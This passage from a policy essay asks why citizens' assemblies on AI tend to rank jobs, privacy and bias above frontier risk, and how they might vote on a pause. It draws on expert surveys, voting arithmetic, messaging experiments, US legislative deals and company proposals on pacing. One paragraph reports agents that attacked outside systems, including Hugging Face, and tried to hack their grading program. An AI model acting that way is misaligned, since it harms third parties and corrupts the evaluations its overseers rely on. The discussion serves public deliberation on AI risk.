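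The briefing would also have to explain that these numbers are not probabilities of extinction, since AI could cause 100 billion dollars of losses without killing anybody. For the risk of extinction, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of AI causing it this century at roughly 3 per cent. Members should also hear why the experts disagree. The experts differed most over the likelihood of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical precedent. Some thought the idea of AI with its own goals implausible because current systems have no real goals, while others thought it unlikely but possibly catastrophic within a short time. Many of the experts had volunteered and all judged only their own specialities, so they may worry more than AI experts in general. Their answers date from late 2025, so a briefing written now would need newer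 ones.

Each expert could also name three risks, out of the full 24, that worried them most. Only 26.8 per cent named the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6 per cent named dangerous capabilities. (If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent.) If an organiser drew four speakers at random from this group, the chance that none of them had named dangerous capabilities would be 0.784⁴, or about 38 per cent. Real organisers try to choose a balanced set of speakers, but one who was thinking mainly about privacy and public services could assemble four respectable experts who would not bring up frontier risk unless a member asked.

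Giving every risk equal time would not solve this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language version of the study, defines all 24 risks and would make a good handout. But if speakers covered them equally in a six-hour day, AI that pursues its own goals would get 15 minutes, the same as toxic content. Organisers have to leave things out, and a programme focused on the worst possible harm will look very different from one focused on harms members have already experienced. The published account of the Swiss talks lists no session on loss of control, so the choice of speakers is a plausible cause of the omission there.

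### Advice to a government that does not control the laboratories

Assembly members usually recommend things that the body they are advising can do. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* opens with the question "How should your local government use AI?" A county council can decide whether to buy software, but it cannot license the training of a frontier model. In Germany, 78 residents of North Rhine-Westphalia met on eight days between April and June 2026 to advise the state's legislators. Their best-known idea was a care chatbot (Mehr Demokratie, *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*). Neither result is good evidence of the public's view of extinction.

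The experts in the Delphi study gave the main responsibility for almost every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other bodies that make the rules. Switzerland can make rules, but the leading developers are American and Chinese, so Swiss members might have considered loss of control someone else's responsibility. People in the seven-country survey tended to prefer international to national governance of AI. But in the survey before the Swiss assembly, 31 per cent wanted the Swiss government to bear the main responsibility and only 7 per cent chose international organisations, according to the EPFL AI Center.

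The Swiss members went beyond domestic measures, asking for stronger copyright protection in "a basic national and international legal framework" and for more international research. They could also have asked for a treaty on uncontrolled AI. The Belgian panel was advising the whole EU, and the English panel's first recommendation was a global governing body. The level of government therefore explains the results in Snohomish County and North Rhine-Westphalia much better than those of the three broad panels.

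### Five votes for eight issues

An assembly that starts with many concerns has to shorten the list, and the method can matter as much as the members' opinions. Suppose 40 members have identified eight issues, each member may vote for five, and the five issues with the most votes go forward. All 40 say that loss of control is important, but they all rank it sixth. They agree on the top four, in varying order. For fifth place, 14 members choose copyright, 13 the environment and 13 bias. If everyone votes for their top five, copyright takes the last place and loss of control gets no votes.

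| Issue | Votes | Members who rank it below loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 40 | 0 |
| Jobs | 40 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 40 | 0 |
| Education | 40 | 0 |
| Copyright | 14 | 26 |
| Environment | 13 | 27 |
| Bias | 13 | 27 |
| Loss of control | 0 | – |

Loss of control gets no votes, because members have only five votes each and would have given it their sixth. Copyright goes forward with 14 votes, even though 26 of the 40 members think loss of control matters more and would choose it in a straight vote between the two. The final report would list only the five chosen issues, so a reader might assume that nobody cared about loss of control.

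The example is invented, but the Swiss assembly also cut eight clusters of issues to five. On the last day, members voted where necessary on which proposals to keep. They could keep two per issue for politicians and two for society at large. The final report gives no vote counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a concern that members shared but ranked second was lost. The margin could have been small. The EPFL AI Center reports that in the survey of policy priorities, 41 per cent of respondents chose ethical guidelines and transparency and 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled AI. Privacy was well ahead of both, so a rule that kept only the top two priorities would have excluded uncontrolled AI by one percentage point.

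### Do people avoid the subject?

The causes so far have been organisers' choices. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that human psychology is also an obstacle, for three reasons. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they encounter them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster sounds unrealistic. And because nobody has lived through an AI takeover, people struggle to connect it to their own lives, which makes them engage with it less.

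If this is right, even an assembly with a good remit and good speakers might return to discussing jobs and children. But the evidence for the three barriers comes mostly from older research on other subjects, such as how families talk about cancer. The paper's own message test did not show which barrier affected people's responses. It compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, by repeatedly asking people which of four messages was most compelling and which was least. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, although its detailed results rank it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

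The lack of a personal connection fits the results better than fear of death does. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death on a huge scale, yet they did better than messages about inequality, mental health or existential risk. Messages about children did better still, and people in focus groups connected that theme with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The lack of a personal connection would also explain why the English panel discussed a danger people can picture, such as a weapon, but not a runaway AI. The polls are evidence against all three barriers. About 60 per cent of people in them are concerned about loss of control, so many people can evidently think about it, even if they don't sign petitions about it.

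The paper's advice goes well beyond this evidence. It recommends campaigning on jobs and children to make AI a bigger political issue, on the expectation that the resulting demand for regulation will also help reduce catastrophic risks. The study did not test whether someone who signs a petition about chatbots and children will later support limits on frontier models. An assembly also differs from a campaign because its members have already agreed to give up several days and don't need a slogan to get their attention. And if safety advocates take the advice, future members will arrive having heard even more about jobs and children, and even less about loss of control.

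### What people conclude after learning more

In the best experiment on deliberation about AI, people became more supportive of using it, although safety advocates sometimes hope that learning about AI will make people more worried. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll in Norway about three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and deciding on parole. Participants read briefings, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. A control group answered the same surveys without deliberating.

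The study's supplementary material, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the averages for 118 people who deliberated and a control group of 89 who did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, support for AI in parole decisions rose from 3.6 to 4.5 among those who deliberated, moving them from slightly against to slightly in favour, and fell from 3.5 to 3.4 in the control group. Across the three uses, deliberation raised support by between 0.85 and 1 point, a large change for one day of discussion. Weighting the results to match the population made almost no difference, although 61 per cent of participants had higher education, against 36 per cent of the people invited.

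The Swiss members also liked AI more at the end than at the start. At a Meta forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, positive views of AI rose after deliberation, especially among people who had known little about it, according to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. A safety advocate could reasonably worry about these results.

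However, none of them can be used to predict what an assembly would say about frontier risk. The Norwegians were judging whether a public agency should use a particular tool, in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and their briefings were about refugees, sick leave and prisoners. The survey had no question about whether AI might escape human control, so it could not have detected a change of opinion on that. A person can support using software to suggest a town for a refugee family and still want to stop a company from building AI smarter than any human.

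Opinion moved the other way at an event about extinction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, agreement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

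That is an increase from 83 to 85 of the 89 people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, also rose, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

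The audience had chosen to attend an event about a bluntly titled book, and it was far more worried than the public to begin with. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement about a global priority. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who have just heard a speaker argue that something is dangerous may feel some pressure to report more concern. Only one side had a speaker, although Kestin put the objections. The bigger difference from an assembly is that people could agree with the statement without having to choose between preventing extinction and protecting jobs, or to draft a law. All 40 members in the voting example could have agreed that loss of control should be a global priority and still have given it no votes.

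People in Norway became keener on useful applications of AI after learning about them, while people at Harvard became more afraid of extinction after learning about that. The simplest explanation is that people's views shift towards the material they are given. If so, the choice of briefings and speakers would matter more than any general effect of learning about AI. Two studies with such different participants and formats cannot establish this, but anyone who cites one of them to predict the outcome of an assembly can be countered with the other.

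### Whether the members weighed the risk and put it lower

The members may have considered frontier risk and thought it less pressing than other issues. The best evidence is the English panel, whose members had just followed a summit on frontier AI. They can hardly have missed the subject, yet they recommended other things. Most of the specialists in the Delphi study also left dangerous capabilities out of their top three, so such a judgment need not come from ignorance. If the members reasoned this way, they ranked frontier risk low, and the published list left out low-ranked concerns.

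Members of the same panel said afterwards that they had wanted to hear more about AI as a weapon of mass destruction. This is evidence against this reading, because people who had weighed a danger and found it minor would be unlikely to ask for more on it. They may have taken it seriously without knowing what to propose. There is even less evidence in the Swiss case, because the final report does not name the cluster of issues that the members dropped.

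Records of the deliberation could settle much of this. The Norwegian researchers kept transcripts of both the small groups and the full sessions, and share anonymised versions on request. The Swiss members agreed on the first day to keep their group discussions confidential, which probably rules out publishing transcripts. The organisers could still publish the names of the eight clusters, the vote counts and the speakers' slides without identifying anyone.

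If the slides do not cover loss of control and none of the eight clusters mentions it, the members probably never considered it as a group, and the omission isn't evidence of how they would have ranked it. If it was one of the eight and came a close sixth in the vote, the cut-off is the more likely cause. Members' reasons matter most if it was on the list and did badly. They may have thought that it won't happen, which is a judgment about the risk itself, that Switzerland can't do anything about it, which is a judgment about the level of government, or that they didn't understand it well enough, which is a complaint about the information phase. The final vote would look the same in all three cases, so organisers would have to write the reasons down at the time or ask each member for them in the exit survey.

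## Whether priority for jobs, bias and privacy takes anything away from frontier safety

According to step 2 of the argument, if an assembly's members weigh frontier risk but put jobs, bias and privacy above it, frontier safety loses something it would have kept without the assembly. That can happen only if the concerns compete. They might compete for the public's worry or for legislators' time and money, or the rules for one problem might make another worse.

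### Does worry about one harm crowd out worry about another?

People who work on bias and other present harms have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

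The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was statistically borderline after correcting for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

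Safety advocates who fear assemblies need to know about the opposite effect, because a report that puts jobs and privacy first is a message about immediate harms and might make people worry less about extinction. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the experiments, pointed out that they do not settle this and suggested why the two effects might differ. Somebody who fears extinction will probably want to halt AI development, which would also help with bias and job losses, but somebody who thinks that bias is the real problem may be satisfied with an unbiased system, however powerful it is.

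Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could show whether discussing immediate harms lowers concern about existential risks, because the people who read only about immediate harms also rated existential risks. Their article plots those ratings but does not report the size of the effect, which another researcher could calculate fairly easily from the public data. No other published experiment appears to have tested this.

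Two studies come close to addressing this question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages about jobs and children but did not check whether they changed anyone's views on catastrophic risk. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action. If that holds more widely, an assembly that put jobs first might build less demand for regulation of any kind than its supporters hope.

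Experts' worries do not divide neatly into frontier and everyday risks either. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 23.5 per cent of experts named the concentration of power among their top three concerns and 22.1 per cent named disinformation. Both shares were slightly higher than the share that named dangerous capabilities. An assembly that ranked deepfakes near the top would be fairly close to expert opinion.

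On this evidence, worrying more about one AI problem doesn't seem to make the public worry less about others. But an assembly's final list often has a fixed number of places, so a member who becomes more worried about every problem can still have only five votes to divide among them.

### What the recommendations would do to frontier AI

A recommendation can reduce frontier risk even if the assembly made it for another reason. The table sorts typical assembly requests by their probable effect.

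| Recommendation | Effect on frontier safety | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Helps | Auditors can also test for dangerous capabilities |
| Human control over AI decisions | Helps | Developers must build systems that people can overrule |
| An international governing body | Helps | Countries gain a place to agree on limits |
| Defence against cybercrime | Helps | Better security also limits attacks by more capable AI |
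| Labels for human-made work | None | Developers can build and release the same models |
| Retraining for workers | None | It changes what workers can do, not what AI can do |
| Subsidies for a national AI industry | May harm | More companies join the race |
| Faster development to stay competitive | May harm | Companies have less time for testing |

Audits set up to address one harm can also help address another. An audit body needs Parliament to provide a legal right to inspect AI systems, staff who can test them, and penalties for companies that refuse. It needs these whether it is checking if a system makes biased hiring decisions or if it could help someone make a pathogen. Once the body exists, a government can add tests for dangerous capabilities much more easily than it could set up a new institution.

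An audit body would be less useful if it could inspect only products on sale, because a company can keep its most capable model for internal use. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Seductive Salience* that most heavy-handed frontier rules would quickly push companies to keep their advanced systems internal. Leicht thinks this would reduce the public's influence over what happens next.

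A label for human-made work does not make frontier AI safer. It lets buyers know that a person wrote the novel or painted the picture, which may be very valuable to writers and painters. But it applies when the work is sold, long after a company has trained and released its model. Even if every novel in Switzerland carried such a label, an AI system that could help somebody build a biological weapon would be as dangerous as before. The label also takes nothing away from frontier safety, except perhaps some of a ministry's time.

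The Belgian panel's call for the EU to invest and move quickly might do harm by shortening the time that companies spend on testing. A developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can test a new model for up to six months and still release it first. If a subsidy helps the rival narrow the gap to two months, the leader must cut its testing to two months or risk losing its lead. A new competitor also adds one more party to any agreement to slow down. The harm is far from certain, since the money might go to hospitals and universities that use AI rather than to companies that build frontier models, and a European developer would have to follow European law.

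The Belgian panel also wanted humans to keep ultimate control of AI in defence, so a single list can contain some recommendations that help frontier safety and others that harm it. A safety advocate would learn less about their effects from the order of the list than from asking what each recommendation would require of the companies that build the most capable systems.

### Parliamentary time, money and political deals

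Legislators can pass only a few laws on AI, so a broad agenda could delay frontier rules even if every item on it is harmless. The best example is Britain, where the Labour government initially planned a narrow bill on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In June 2025 it postponed regulation for at least a year to prepare a broader bill covering both safety and copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. Frontier rules then had to wait for a settlement between technology companies and artists.

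Copyright was not the only cause of the delay. Three months earlier, the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) had linked a delay to the government's wish to stay close to Washington. The narrow bill might have stalled anyway. Still, an assembly that asked for stronger copyright protection, as the Swiss one did, could give a government a respectable reason to widen a bill and delay it.

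In the United States, concerns about other AI harms first protected frontier rules and then became something to trade for them. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have stopped states from regulating frontier developers as well as chatbots. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* recounts that 99 senators voted it down after popular opposition. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn was a leading opponent, and others ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Safety advocates could not have raised that opposition alone, so concern about other harms preserved states' ability to pass frontier laws.

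A year later the White House proposed a deal, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package under negotiation would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn was leading the work on the text. A legislator who cared mainly about children and artists could have accepted this in good faith, and states would have been unable to regulate frontier AI during that time.

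In the same month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which made the opposite trade. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, while freezing state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The audits would have served frontier safety, but the draft tied them to a loss of consumer protection, which gave people with other concerns a reason to oppose them.

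These deals suggest that legislators' willingness to trade matters more than how an assembly ranks its priorities. If an assembly put children's safety first and didn't mention frontier AI, its report would help supporters of a deal like the White House's argue for it. If the assembly also recommended independent testing of new models, even as its fifth priority, opponents could quote that recommendation against the deal.

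The Senate did run short of time in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators had a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that the parties had not yet agreed on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Disagreement over the bill itself therefore seems to have delayed it more than competition from bills on jobs or privacy did.

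Money is also scarce, but there appears to be no documented case of an assembly diverting it from frontier safety. If a government responded to an assembly by spending 60 million francs on retraining and 10 million on an audit body, safety advocates might resent the ratio. But they would have lost money only if the government would otherwise have spent more than 10 million on something equally useful for frontier safety, and many governments would have spent nothing.

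### Natural allies or a diluted agenda

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used to argue that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he publicly admitted that he had been wrong and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his observation that the "AI safety and AI ethics coalitions" have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

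Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants safety advocates to cooperate with groups focused on other harms from AI. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and children's safety "symptoms" of the same disease, a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. McCoy argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence by themselves, and that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and leave out their concerns if they don't join other groups. An earlier forum post, *We are fighting a shared battle*, similarly argues that people worried about different harms all have to deal with the same few companies.

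Leicht thinks the drawbacks of such alliances outweigh their benefits. Frontier rules have to be precise, because the technology changes quickly and a badly designed rule can be worse than none. A popular movement needs simple demands and cannot easily change them. Leicht gives the example of a movement to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Such a movement would also tend to drift towards bias, the environment or general hostility to corporations, since more voters already care about those. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) offers some support for a narrow approach. It describes a draft that concentrated on frontier developers and left out most companies that only use AI, after broader bills had repeatedly failed.

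Safety advocates can also lose political support through their association with other AI causes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that existential and everyday worries rarely conflict, but it also says that the politics of AI ethics had made the word "safety" unacceptable to the Trump administration and many in Congress. That claim is now dated, because by September 2026 a Republican committee chair was negotiating an AI safety bill with a Democrat.

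McCoy and Leicht disagree more about the kind of political fight ahead than about the facts. The moratorium's defeat is good evidence that people with different worries can block a law together, as Leicht accepts. But they only had to agree on opposing it. Leicht observes that the same groups wanted different things once Congress turned to what it should do instead. An assembly's broad list of concerns should therefore be more welcome to a safety advocate who mainly hopes to stop bad laws than to one who wants a carefully drafted licensing system.

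An assembly also poses less risk than the movement Leicht fears. It disbands after its last weekend, so it cannot change its aims or keep pressing an outdated demand for years. Its members write recommendations in plain language, and officials have to turn them into law, which leaves time to correct an imprecise one. Leicht's objection becomes much stronger if a government puts all the recommendations into a single bill, as Britain planned to do with safety and copyright.

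## Whether an assembly would reject a pause

No lottery-selected group has yet voted on a pause in AI development, so forecasts of such a vote rest on arguments and opinion polls. These forecasts conflict, partly because people use "pause" for very different proposals. Someone who wants every AI company to stop work tomorrow and someone who wants them to stop only if a model escapes its developers' control may give a pollster the same answer, but they could easily vote on opposite sides in an assembly.

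### Four proposals that people call a pause

An immediate national halt would make companies in one country stop developing more capable AI, whatever companies elsewhere did. A conditional pause would begin only when a danger sign appeared that officials or assembly members had defined in advance. Under an international agreement, several countries would stop together. Limits on pace would let development continue, but only at an agreed speed or up to a level of ability for which the developer had shown adequate safeguards. Commentators often add together support for such limits and support for a pause, although limits are not strictly a pause.

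| Proposal | What would happen at first | An objection members would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate national halt | Companies in that country stop | Rivals abroad carry on |
| Conditional pause | Nothing, until the danger sign appears | People will dispute whether it has appeared |
| International agreement | Nothing, until enough countries sign | Some countries may cheat |
| Limits on pace | Companies slow down, or prove their safeguards before going further | Pace is hard to measure |

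Some countries would lose more than others from a national halt. Switzerland would lose little if members of a Swiss assembly voted for one and it took effect, but the halt would also achieve little, since none of the leading developers is Swiss. American members would be voting to stop several of the world's leading AI companies while their Chinese rivals kept working.

A conditional pause would be hard to apply, even though it sounds moderate, as an incident in 2026 illustrates. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused catastrophic damage. It also concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss, because nobody was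 hurt and the economic damage was minimal. If an assembly had already recommended a pause after "a serious loss of control", ministers would now be arguing about whether this incident was serious enough to count.

Members could prevent some of that argument by defining the danger sign precisely. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that assemblies set limits like this one before an emergency. Engineers would have to say which signs they can detect, and members would decide how alarming a sign must be before society gives up the benefits of further progress.

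### What the companies proposed in autumn 2026

Until September 2026, an assembly that discussed slowing AI down would have heard the heads of the leading companies argue against it. On 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thought recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up progress since the summer and could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

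Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

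Amodei drew the line more sharply in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe the last point, which amounts to a conditional pause, with Anthropic deciding whether the condition is met. In the same essay, he asks for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An assembly that voted against a pause and for a speed limit would therefore agree with Amodei on both.

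OpenAI has proposed something similar. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). He suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared yardstick. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so OpenAI, like Amodei, is not proposing a halt.

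Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Two models can have the same perplexity, yet one can be far better at hacking because its developer trained it further on that task. Members of an assembly could not be expected to choose the right measure, but they could decide who has to show that the safeguards are adequate, and what should happen to a company that cannot show this.

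These statements make an assembly more likely to support some kind of slowdown, because members could now do so without opposing the two companies' leaders. They may also make it less likely to support an immediate halt, because they give worried members a milder option with respectable backing.

Members should also hear from critics of the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Letting them keep that advantage may be a sensible way to get companies to agree, but a suspicious member could see it as a plan to protect the leading companies. Some members might vote against the limits the companies propose because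 they want stricter ones.

### Barnett's forecast and the experts behind it

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett answered Greenblatt's question by predicting that 100 randomly chosen people would let AI continue at roughly its current rate, but he first objected to the exercise. He thought that people reason differently about public policy than about their own lives, so the group's verdict would be poor evidence of what its members want for themselves. He also thought several months of study would be too short, because we trust people with PhDs to design vaccine policy over people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online.

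Greenblatt and Barnett also disagreed about whether public consent could justify the risk. Greenblatt had written that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for AI's benefits, though he doubted that they had. Barnett replied that a whole society cannot meaningfully consent, and asked whether anyone had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. An assembly's verdict therefore matters more on Greenblatt's view than on Barnett's. If a well-informed assembly accepted the risk, Greenblatt would have some reason to think taking it was more legitimate, even if he still thought it unwise.

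Barnett expected members to defer to experts who favoured roughly the current pace, but people do not defer to every expert. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 69 per cent would most trust sources such as university and non-profit AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Trust in AI companies and their leaders was much lower. The Norwegians who became keener on AI in public services after a day with briefings and experts may have been deferring, or they may have learned something. The English panel's recommendations did not follow the summit's focus on frontier AI, which is evidence against simple deference. Experts also disagree about AI, so members have to decide which of them to believe.

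Some expert opinion has moved since June 2025. Amodei, Altman and many employees of AI companies now want a slower pace. Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Yoshua Bengio has gone further and written an open letter asking people at frontier companies to consider leaving. But Bengio was already worried, so the letter reflects growing urgency more than a change of mind. Most AI experts could also have quite different views about pace from these prominent individuals.

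Barnett counted policy-makers among the experts, and the most powerful of them, Donald Trump, has not changed his position. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly in the United States would almost certainly hear that argument.

If members do defer, Barnett's forecast now needs only a modest revision. They would probably support agreed limits on pace, whereas in 2025 they might have settled for "slightly slower". They would still reject an immediate halt, because Amodei rejects one too. The sizeable minority that Barnett expected to insist on staying ahead of China might matter more than the majority, because under a rule that requires 75 per cent support, 26 members out of 100 can block any proposal.

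### Landemore and Tang's case for slowing down together

Landemore and Tang start from the same fear of rivals but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe a race among American companies within a race between the United States and China. The companies' best excuse for resisting regulation is that China will win if America slows down, so ending the international race would also weaken the case for the domestic one.

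Landemore and Tang think that both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which comes from a parable by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and they chase hares only when they stop trusting each other. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country could take by racing on alone.

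Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a country values the possible results as follows:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 6 | 6 |

Racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.6. A country that thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of slowing down will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed down. At 70 per cent, it would slow down without anyone forcing it to.

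Now suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 12 instead of 6. The country would do better by racing whatever the rival did, even if it fully trusted the rival to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it seems to be how Trump sees the contest. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their case therefore depends on governments taking the danger seriously, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will value the lead more highly and keep racing.

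If the race is a stag hunt, each side needs assurance that the others are cooperating. Landemore and Tang say that this takes verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Verification has begun, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to outside evaluators. But these evaluators work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against risk thresholds that the companies set, so they cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose an independent citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity. Its members would have no commercial lead to protect, and most would come from countries with no leading AI company.

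Members could not inspect a model, so they would still depend on evaluators for the facts. They could judge whether the thresholds were strict enough and whether each side had kept its promises. It is much less certain that the US or Chinese government would believe them. Each government would want to know who had run the lottery in the other country and whether members there could speak freely.

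Timing is also a problem, because the world might need a slowdown in order to hold the assembly that was supposed to make the slowdown possible. In August, Landemore wrote that a global, in-person process ending in a global assembly would be the right approach if we had a few years, but that we may not have that long. Amodei lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of a slower pace.

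Landemore and Tang explain how an assembly could help a slowdown hold. Whether members would vote for one is a separate question, but their argument is relevant to it. A national assembly considering an immediate halt is deciding only for its own country. Its members could reject the halt because they expect the rival country to race, and still prefer that both countries slow down. A vote against stopping alone would then not be evidence that members oppose an international agreement.

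### What people tell pollsters about pace

Opinion polls show much more support for slowing AI down than Barnett's forecast suggests, though the size of the majority depends on the question. The table lists polls of Americans from the past 14 months. The Fox News, CBS, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Economist figures come from Hendrix, and the two June results come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

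| Pollster and date | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Fox News, Jan. 2026 | 1,005 voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% too quickly |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
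| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Mandatory standards, or the ban? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 Sept. 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 Sept. 2026 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated, keep the pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
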